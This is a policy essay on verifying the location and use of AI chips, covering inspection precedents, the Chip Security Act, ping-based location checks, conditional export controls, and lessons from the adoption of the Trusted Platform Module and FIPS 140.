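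Enforcement is weak as well. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor from a distance. It mainly provides evidence, and other states decide how to respond. Belfield's export ban would make that response more predictable by attaching a penalty to a failed check. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets one member request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. This tool suits AI chips fairly well, because a state that suspects a hidden data centre could formally request an inspection.

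AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that make it more important to track chips from the factory onwards. Border guards cannot detect a crate of AI chips by its radiation, as they can with nuclear material. And because a trained model is data, inspectors who discover a violation late cannot be sure of finding every copy.

The last objection is to intrusive inspection, which has defeated agreements before. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets. Remote methods reveal less about them, but inspectors cannot use infrared images and power readings to tell AI training from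 a climate simulation.

Belfield suggests restricting inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks. Inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without looking at the model. If they needed to examine a training run, the two sides could use a neutral cluster that both trust. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason for optimism, since it brings inspectors into commercial chemical plants, which also have trade secrets. But a chemical company rarely has to worry that the inspector's government is trying to build the same product.

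### The politics in late 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown or a treaty, and it does not mention chips. Its signatories include senior figures such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. One can therefore support the letter and still favor starting with the market route.

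The United States and China have resumed talks on AI, but on smaller issues. They held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. At a summit in Washington that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

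Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, they agreed at the meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. None of these announced terms limits AI training or provides for inspections. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the gathering that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks.

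Chips are still a source of conflict between the US and Chinese governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the dialogue relates to chip export controls among the issues the two sides need to settle. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

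## The case for national law and export conditions

The United States can put conditions on NVIDIA's exports without China's consent. NVIDIA, AMD and Google design their AI chips under American jurisdiction, and US export law covers those chips even when one foreign company resells them to another. Supporters of national law think this gives a single government most of what industry standards and treaties lack. Congress can act without the agreement from rivals that a treaty requires, and a company that ignores a statute risks prosecution, which a standards body cannot bring.

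A law also addresses a commercial problem that discourages voluntary adoption. If NVIDIA alone added a location check that buyers disliked, some would switch to AMD, so neither company has much reason to go first. Requiring the check of both companies would leave the competition between them roughly unchanged, and only designers outside US jurisdiction would gain.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to create such a duty. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025. He leads it with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to *Action Alert* (2026), a call for votes from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The original draft covered the export categories for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,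 from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software authentication among the mechanisms the draft would have allowed. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill before advancing it on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to both *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, and the list of congressional actions in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, but the bill clearly passed the committee easily. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

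Despite the bill's name, the committee's version would not necessarily require any change to chips. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with audits of foreign data centres. Other options include company declarations and ping-based signals, in which a chip responds to a server that times the reply. Whatever the department chooses must allow "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

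Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might see coming. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason, and the fact that a smuggler fooled inspectors in Malaysia is a good argument for doing the same with AI chips. Rehman also notes that the 2025 draft had shorter deadlines, and suspects that industry pressure led to the longer ones.

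In July 2026, senior senators added the bill to a set of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. The set also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. That same week, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its price and the war in Iran.

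On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Even so, the director of an AI safety campaign group told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing was no more than 65 per cent.

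The Chip Security Act was not law as of 4 December. If it becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, more than two and a half years after Huizenga introduced the bill. That would be quick for a treaty but slower than Caliptra, which took about two years from its founding to its first release.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, NVIDIA's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).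 They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster co-sponsors the bill and the association's members sell the chips, so neither is neutral. They may also have been answering different questions. An engineer can agree that a chip can respond to a timed signal without promising that millions of chips will do so reliably, in other people's data centres, by a legal deadline.

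Other evidence suggests the association's objection is too strong. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of the bill, says developers have already demonstrated location checks by signal delay on NVIDIA's H100. A demonstration is much smaller than a global system, but "untested" is no longer quite accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) describes a range of methods that could be in place within about a year, which is also the bill's deadline.

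NVIDIA has since acted as though at least some tracking is practical. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused. The announcement came three days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee, so it is hard to know how voluntary the move was. The threat of a law may have achieved part of what the law would require, in which case the effect could fade if Congress loses interest.

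### How timing a signal limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, however the owner sends the signal. Ordinary internet traffic runs through glass fibre, where light moves at about two thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres. A regulator can safely use the lower limit only if the owner has no faster connection. A chip 1,400 kilometres away with a direct microwave link could answer in about 9.3 milliseconds and would wrongly appear to be within 1,000 kilometres.

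In practice, routers, indirect cable routes and the chip's computation of the signature also delay the answer. The round trip to a chip 300 kilometres from the server takes 3 milliseconds through straight fibre, but the whole exchange might easily take 10, which would show only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres. Someone therefore has to run trusted servers fairly close to the data centres to get a useful estimate. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

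The precision the check needs depends on geography. A server in Singapore has a wide margin because mainland China is so far away. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Timing can often identify the country, but it is much less useful for finding a particular building. According to Voltgrid News, CSET expects accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Over fibre, that distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip.

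A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip in Shenzhen or from a legitimate one on a congested network, so someone still has to visit the site to find out which.

GPS would be more precise, but Transformer notes that its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think-tank paper that set out the delay-based method in detail, accepts the loss of precision because the method's results are harder to fake. A well-resourced adversary who extracted a chip's signing key could still answer location checks from a permitted country while the chip ran elsewhere.

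### CSET's advice to start with a flexible rule

In CSET's September 2026 study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based checks, which use timed signals, with the alternatives. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Ping-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible, ahead of inventory-management tools, inspections by post or video, and other ways of locating a device. One weakness of inventory software, for example, is that it records whatever its users enter.

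Ping-based checks cost less than physical inspections and become more attractive as the number of chips grows. CSET recommends a central system of timed signals, with inspectors following up the leads. It expects the system to make smuggling more expensive but not to stop it.

The cost is less certain than supporters of the bill sometimes suggest. Advocates tend to repeat an IAPS estimate of under $1 million, which covers setting up a software-only scheme and running it for several years. CSET calls the cost "non-trivial", which sounds higher. The two may be counting different things, since $1 million would not pay for many visits to foreign data centres.

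In CSET's view, regulators should at first let each responsible company use the form of location verification it prefers, rather than choose one technology for all of them. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, would either require the methods that had worked best or leave the rule flexible.

This plan combines a legal mandate with the market route. The mandate requires every exporter to act, even if its customers would prefer that it didn't. Companies develop competing designs, and commercial use shows which ones work outside a laboratory. However, a company that finds its customers' chips in China creates a problem for itself, so some companies may prefer the method least likely to find any. BIS would learn more from the trial if it inspected a sample of sites itself and compared its findings with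 the companies' reports.

CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several resales. Otherwise the trail can easily end at the first resale, because the original exporter knows only its own customer. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. In each case, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A standards body could write the specification for such an operator, but it could not make every chip owner report to that operator.

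### Relaxing export limits for secure chips

Governments can also use export law as an incentive, as CNAS proposed. A conditional export control keeps a restriction in place but loosens it for chips with approved security features. Chip designers can still leave the features out, but they will have a smaller market. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, argues that this approach could let American firms keep their foreign customers and give the government better security without spending more. The looser rules would not apply to China or Russia, where chip owners might try to defeat the features.

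Suppose a feature costs the designer $20 million to develop and the looser limits allow 10,000 extra sales. The feature pays for itself if each of those sales brings in more than $2,000 of profit, which is a small amount for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

The proposal cites a precedent from a January 2025 framework, in which BIS made one kind of bulk import approval depend on whether the applicant could verify that its chips stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay-based location checks as an acceptable method. Four months later, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the framework. The precedent shows that officials could write such a condition, but also that a new administration can quickly drop one that is not in a statute.

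Conditional export controls need a real restriction to relax, and the proposal described a large gap in the existing restriction. Under an exception for small orders, a firm could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year. rebuilding.tech wanted to cut this to 200 in less trusted countries, because smugglers can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. To buy 100,000 chips in a year, a smuggler would then need 500 companies instead of 59, which would cost $1.5 million at $3,000 each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a shipment to Russia of 8,000 chips worth $300 million, and at that price 100,000 chips would be worth $3.75 billion. Setting up the extra companies would therefore hardly affect the profit. The lower cap would help mainly because 500 new companies buying AI chips are harder to hide than 59.

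### Objections to a mandate

Many of the objections concern trust. Foreign buyers may not want hardware that the US government can control, and NVIDIA has promised them chips with no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The text it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This stops the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it does not obviously stop a company from installing one or Congress from requiring one later.

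Foster has given buyers a reason to worry about later laws by telling MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill for 2027. Under that bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to prove that it had one before it could connect. The bill is separate from the Chip Security Act and may never pass, but a foreign government planning a data centre for the next five years would probably take it into account.

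A new security feature can also create a new point of attack, because intruders can probe firmware that answers outside servers. The risk seems modest for a timed reply, which uses a key and signing function that NVIDIA's newer chips already have for attestation. It would be more serious for a feature that could slow or stop the chip, since an attacker who took control of that feature could disable an entire data centre.

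Lost sales are harder to estimate. Buyers of the most advanced chips have few alternatives to American designs, so a location check alone may not drive many of them away. Smaller customers and those who can manage with older technology have more choice. If rival designers catch up, any condition costs more in lost sales, and the United States loses some of its power to impose conditions.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even a correct location reveals little about who controls a chip or how it is used. A GPU in Singapore might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The Chip Security Act does not deal with this problem, because a Chinese developer who rents a chip in Malaysia never moves it. Supporters reply that rental needs a separate rule. According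 to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act includes language on remote access, and NVIDIA has said it will apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

The act's limits matter most to anyone hoping that national law could replace a treaty. Its requirement applies only to chips that are exported to a foreign country or change hands within one, so it doesn't cover chips that American companies install at home. Designers who complied by adding a feature to the chip would probably put it in the whole product line, but no American owner would have to switch it on. The act would therefore give Chinese officials no information about what was running in a data centre in Texas.

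## What the Trusted Platform Module shows about voluntary adoption

The computer industry has tried to spread a security chip through a voluntary standard. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small processor that stores cryptographic keys and records which software a computer has started. More than two billion devices contain one, although no general law required it. But most owners left the module switched off for over a decade, and Microsoft did more than customers to change that.

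### From an industry alliance to two billion devices

Intel first tried to identify PCs on its own, by giving the Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. The public disliked the idea. According to Ross Anderson's *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Intel then set up a consortium with Microsoft and other companies. Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and a leading critic of the consortium's work, thought the public's reaction had made Intel "seek safety in numbers".

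That alliance dates from 1999, according to ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*. The alliance published a specification in 2000, and IBM was selling laptops with an early chip by May 2002. In 2003 it became the Trusted Computing Group, the body whose DICE method Caliptra now uses. The first widely deployed module, version 1.1b, came out the same year, according to *History of the TPM*.

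TPM 1.2 became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009). It depended on SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers were learning to attack. TPM 2.0, released in 2014, lets manufacturers change algorithms without rewriting the standard. ISO and IEC adopted TPM 2.0 in 2015.

The module also became cheap. eWeek described manufacturers adding it to network chips and other parts that a PC needed anyway. AMD and Intel now provide the same functions in their processors' firmware, so a PC no longer needs a separate chip.

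### How the module records a boot sequence

A computer starts in stages, and each stage measures the next one before handing over control. The measurement is a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the code. The module keeps a running total in a register, which starts at zero when the power comes on. Software cannot write to this register directly. It can only ask the module to perform one operation:

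new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

A toy example shows why this works. It replaces the real hash with a rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The genuine firmware, boot loader and operating-system kernel have measurements of 12, 45 and 30, and an attacker's boot loader has a measurement of 46.

| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement under attack | Register |
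|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Kernel | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

The attacker changed only the middle stage, but the final value is 40 instead of 33. The final value also depends on the order of the stages, so starting the boot loader before the firmware would give 19. The malicious boot loader cannot erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran.

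It could still report a false value for the kernel. With the toy rule, reporting 23 instead of 30 would bring the register back to 33. A real hash function prevents this, because nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output. The final value therefore proves the whole sequence, provided the first piece of code, the root of trust, reported correctly.

The register has two main uses. First, an owner can set the module to release the key to an encrypted disk only when the register holds the expected value. Microsoft's BitLocker does this, and nobody outside the machine has to be involved. Second, in remote attestation, the module signs the register's value for an outside verifier. The module does not itself block bad software in either case. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), describes it as "an observer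 by design".

### Shipped, switched on and used for attestation

Shipments grew quickly. In 2006 the research firm IDC expected 80 per cent of laptops to have a module by 2009. A 2008 blog post, *state of trusted computing*, summarised Aberdeen Group research that found almost every business PC came with one by that year. Estimates of the total for 2011 range from over 300 million to over 500 million, which suggests that the counts were rough. Laptop Mag's *What is TPM 2.0* put the total above two billion in 2021, and the Trusted Computing Group was still using the two billion figure in October 2026.

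Aberdeen found in 2008 that few companies had switched the module on. In 2011 Steven Sprague, the chief executive of Wave Systems, said the industry consensus was that no more than 1 to 2 per cent of modules were in use, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. That is at most 4 to 8 million of the 400 million PCs with the module. Wave sold software for managing the modules, so Sprague had a reason to stress the untapped market, and there was no real way to check his figure.

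Other evidence from that year supports it, though. *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (Wilson, 2011) reported from an NSA-sponsored conference for supporters of the technology. A speaker asked everyone who thought it was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did. The large deployments Sprague could name were at the accounting firm PwC, with 85,000 seats, and the chemical company BASF, with about 80,000 devices.

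Better figures exist for recent years, because Windows 11 needs a module and companies wanted to know which PCs could run it. Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking computers, scanned about 30 million Windows devices. In its first results, reported in TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses*, only about half of workstations passed the TPM test. Another 28 per cent had no compatible module or had not enabled it. By October 2022 about 65 per cent passed. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025) found Windows 11 on 60.1 per cent of business deployments in September 2025. Windows 11 officially requires the module to be switched on, so this figure is a rough minimum for the share of business PCs with an active module.

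Adoption of remote attestation is the hardest to chart, because nobody seems to have counted it. As late as 2024, the NSA found that few vendors published the reference measurements a verifier needs, and it found no finished product that combined attestation with this data and used the result to control network access. Simpler versions exist, and Practical 365's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context* (2022) notes that companies managing PCs with Microsoft's Intune may already use boot attestation without realising it.

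The most visible use of remote attestation so far is in a video game. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) announced that *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* would use it from launch on 14 November 2025, with Microsoft's cloud servers checking each player's PC. Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail the check have gone into separate matching pools, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026). Activision is checking for cheats that the player may have installed, so the PC's owner is the suspected attacker. Checking a device for tampering by its owner is the use that matters most for AI chips, and it took more than twenty years to reach a mass market.

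### What moved adoption

Government purchasing is one possible explanation for the growth in shipments. In July 2006, Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* reported that the US Army would soon require a module in every new computer. The Army had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops that contained the module, but had not fully integrated it with its software.

A year later, the Department of Defense memo *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the rule to the whole department. It required branches to buy new computers with a module wherever one was available, and to justify any exception in writing. The memo also made encryption of sensitive data on laptops compulsory, but it did not require the encryption to use the module. It required modules "in anticipation of" future products.

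These rules probably reinforced a trend that had already started. Dell and Gateway were selling the laptops before the Army's mandate, and IDC's forecast of 80 per cent appeared in the same article. The rules also had little visible effect on use, since Sprague's estimate of 1 to 2 per cent came four years after the memo. NSA guidance from 2024 confirmed that a defence organisation could still comply with the general purchasing rule without using the modules it bought, although separate security guides required their use on some devices. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) advised buyers to check on delivery that the module was on.

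Since 28 July 2016, Microsoft has required manufacturers of new Windows PC models to include TPM 2.0 and enable it by default, according to its *TPM recommendations*. Until then, low-cost PCs had often lacked a module. CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016) reports that Microsoft enforced the rule through its hardware certification programme. A PC maker could legally refuse, but selling Windows machines without Microsoft's approval would have hurt most makers' business.

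In June 2021 Microsoft extended the pressure to owners by announcing that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Owners could stay on Windows 10, but Microsoft would stop regular security updates for it in October 2025. The deadline pushed many businesses to upgrade. The share of business deployments on Windows 11 rose by about 26 percentage points in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dochy's figures. Owners could get around the TPM 2.0 requirement, and Microsoft itself published one way to do so, with a warning that those PCs might not receive updates.

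Microsoft left the TPM optional on most versions of Windows Server 2016. BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test* (2022) reports that when Lansweeper scanned virtual servers that year, it found almost none with a TPM enabled. Lansweeper was not surprised, because Windows had never required one. Virtual servers are only a rough comparison for PCs, since an administrator has to set up a TPM for each virtual machine, whereas a new PC arrives with one.

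PC makers first put the Trusted Platform Module, a cheap part, into business machines, though buyers showed little demand for it. Microsoft, the dominant platform owner, later got it installed and switched on in the remaining PCs. Both steps happened without legislation, which supports the case for the market route. But few of the companies that used Windows chose the module for its own sake, and the outcome depended on Microsoft wanting it. Apple, which controls its own platform, stayed out of the Trusted Computing Group and designed its own security chip.

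### The backlash against "trusted computing"

The module's slow start also has a political explanation. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to combine new PC hardware with a protected part of Windows. Critics saw it as a way for media and software companies to control other people's computers. Anderson warned that the technology would "transfer the ultimate control of your PC" to whoever wrote its software. For example, a record company could refuse to send music to a PC unless it proved it was running a player that blocked copying.

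In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". He feared that people would lose the ability to run programs that no company had approved.

Anderson also saw a danger for states, and at a symposium in Berlin imagined a US president in 2010 with one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all the PCs there. An audience member asked about the button for Europe. Governments that import AI chips today have a similar worry about kill switches.

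Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was a more sympathetic critic. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, accepted that protected memory and safer key storage would help owners, and mainly criticized remote attestation. An owner could refuse to report what software the computer was running but could not report it falsely. If a bank wanted customers to use a particular browser, customers could disguise a different browser as that one, and attestation would prevent this. Customers would have no real choice about attesting if the bank denied service to those who refused.

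Schoen proposed a feature called Owner Override, which would let someone physically present at the PC make the module report any software state they chose. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen admitted that people could then no longer use attestation to catch cheats in online games, or to trust a computer without trusting its owner. An arms inspector needs to do the latter, so Owner Override would make attestation useless for a treaty.

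Defenders of the module thought critics were blaming a tool for its worst use. An IBM author, writing in a personal capacity in *tcpa rebuttal*, compared the module to encryption, which terrorists can also use. The comparison is less convincing for attestation, because attestation can help an outsider check up on the user and encryption does not.

### What the concessions cost

The industry never adopted Owner Override, but it did give owners a good deal of control. They could turn the module off or decline to attest. Schoen described both options in 2003, so they were not simply a response to the later campaign. In 2005 the Trusted Computing Group recommended that manufacturers make the module opt-in, and several large vendors shipped PCs with it turned off.

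The group also addressed the fear of tracking. If a module signed everything with one permanent key, websites could compare records and track a PC from site to site. The 2009 standard includes Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a module obtains a credential from an issuer and can then sign messages that prove it holds a valid credential without revealing which module it is. This suits a website that only needs to know that a module is genuine, but it would be much less useful to an export official, who has to identify the specific chip.

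In about 2011, the NSA said in a white paper, *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, published by the Trusted Computing Group, that the opt-in policy had "inadvertently hindered" the use of over 400 million modules. Some vendors shipped the modules turned on and others shipped them turned off, and even one vendor's product lines could differ, so software developers could not rely on finding a working module. The agency wanted manufacturers to be free to ship them ready for use.

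Opt-in explains only part of the disuse. Sprague said that nine times out of ten, the managers Wave visited did not know their PCs had a module. Vendors gave poor instructions, and Sprague estimated that a PC set up for trusted computing might cost $300 more. Some analysts thought the approach was out of date because employees were starting to choose their own devices.

For the first decade or so, the record fits fairly well with the view that the industry won adoption by giving up control over the owner. PC makers shipped hundreds of millions of modules, and the feature that critics feared most went almost unused. In 2015 Stallman called the module "a total failure" at enforcing copy restrictions through attestation, and therefore harmless. But most buyers did not know they had a module, so they could hardly object to it, and nobody can say how many modules would have shipped without the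 concessions.

The concessions also did not last. Microsoft replaced opt-in with a module that was on by default, then required it for the latest Windows. By 2022 Stallman had withdrawn his reassurance and considered the original threat real. In 2025 Microsoft's subsidiary Activision began checking players' PCs.

A company or government that buys AI chips on the strength of a similar promise could reasonably ask how long it will hold.

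### How far the comparison carries to AI chips

AI chips have fewer makers and buyers than PCs, which should make adoption faster. NVIDIA also has some of the power that Microsoft had over PC makers, because it supplies the chip, the firmware and the driver. It already publishes reference measurements, which most PC vendors do not. Data-centre operators are more likely than office managers to know what security hardware they own. NVIDIA's recent decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign GPU-rental companies resembles Microsoft's 2016 rule, although NVIDIA acted under the threat of a law.

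Having few buyers also gives each of them more bargaining power. A hyperscaler that spends billions of dollars on GPUs can bargain with NVIDIA in a way that a person with one PC could not bargain with Microsoft over Windows 11. Google can also use its own TPUs, much as Apple used its own security chip and China developed a rival to the TPM.

Owners replace AI chips sooner than PCs, so a new feature should spread through the installed base faster. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year and every new chip had the feature switched on, the feature would reach 60 per cent of a fleet of constant size in three years, and sooner in a growing one. By comparison, about 65 per cent of the workstations in Lansweeper's scan passed the TPM test six years after Microsoft's rule.

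Companies replaced their PCs several times between 2003 and 2016, but many of the new ones also arrived with the TPM turned off, so faster replacement would not have fixed the module's main problem. For an AI chip, the default setting and the conditions for getting software updates could matter more than when the feature first ships.

The TPM is weaker evidence for controls that owners do not want, such as compute metering. Its disk encryption and safer sign-in features protect the owner, and Activision had a commercial reason to use it to catch cheats. None of the rules that spread the TPM required PCs to report to a public authority.

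## What FIPS 140 shows about government purchasing rules

US defence agencies could satisfy their 2007 rule on Trusted Platform Modules by buying PCs that contained the module, even if they never used it. The federal rule for encryption is stricter. Under FIPS 140, the US standard for products that encrypt data, federal agencies must use products that an accredited laboratory has tested. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats data protected by untested cryptography as "unprotected plaintext", the same as data that was never encrypted.

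No general law requires companies to seek a FIPS 140 certificate, but manufacturers have obtained more than 5,000, including one for NVIDIA's H100 in July 2026. The standard is therefore a good test of how much governments can achieve by refusing to buy products that lack a security feature.

### Four levels of protection

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, meaning hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages or stores keys. NIST issued the first version in 1994, FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and FIPS 140-3 in 2019. FIPS 140-3 follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. That standard was developed from FIPS 140-2.

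Each version has four levels, which differ most clearly in the physical protection they demand.

| Level | Physical protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection | Most software modules |
| 2 | Seals or an opaque coating that show whether someone has tried to get in | NVIDIA's H100 |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover | Many of the devices banks use to store keys |
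| 4 | Sensors that detect a break-in from any direction and erase the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | IBM's security cards for mainframes |

A module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area of the test, so its physical security may be rated higher than its overall level. Apple, for example, labels some of its modules "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

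Level 2 protection only helps if somebody later inspects the device, whereas a Level 3 or 4 device protects its keys automatically. The FlexHEG proposal needs automatic protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for an enclosure that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Level 4 is the closest existing category, but withstanding a national intelligence service is much harder than passing a commercial laboratory's tests.

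### From the laboratory to the certificate

NIST set up the certification programme in July 1995 and runs it jointly with Canada's signals intelligence agency. A product goes through five steps:

1. The manufacturer defines the module's boundary and describes what the module does inside it.
2. An independent laboratory, which the manufacturer pays, checks the encryption algorithms against known answers. It also tests how the module handles keys, who can give it commands and how well it resists tampering.
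3. The laboratory sends a report to the programme and pays NIST a fee.
4. Reviewers question the laboratory, and sometimes the manufacturer has to change the product or its documents.
5. The programme issues a certificate and puts the module on its active list, usually for five years.

The reviewers mostly work from the laboratory's evidence and do not repeat its tests. This keeps the government's role small, but the quality of the result depends on a laboratory whose customer wants to pass. The government's main safeguards are its review and its power to investigate a laboratory's methods.

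### How a federal rule spread to banks and cinemas

At first the head of an agency could waive FIPS 140 in exceptional cases. Congress removed that power in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, so suppliers could no longer seek waivers for uncertified products.

The rule then applied to companies through their contracts. Thales' *FIPS 140 certifications*, a vendor's guide, explains that products that provide encryption need a certificate, or proof that they are getting one, to be on the Defense Department's approved network list. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information face similar requirements for their own systems.

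Private organisations adopted the standard because it saved them from writing and running their own. The payment card industry accepts FIPS 140 Level 3 as one way to show that a device can safely process PINs. Since June 2023, companies that sign software with publicly trusted certificates have had to keep their keys in certified hardware, and FIPS 140 Level 2 is one of the accepted standards. Cloud companies also have their own modules certified, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have multiple entries on NIST's active list.

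Two less obvious products on the list, digital cinema media blocks and postage meters, are more relevant to AI chips. A media block decrypts films, and Hollywood's studios required FIPS 140 protection for it to stop cinemas from copying them. US businesses lease postage meters from authorised providers, and the Postal Service requires certified security inside the meters so that customers cannot print free postage.

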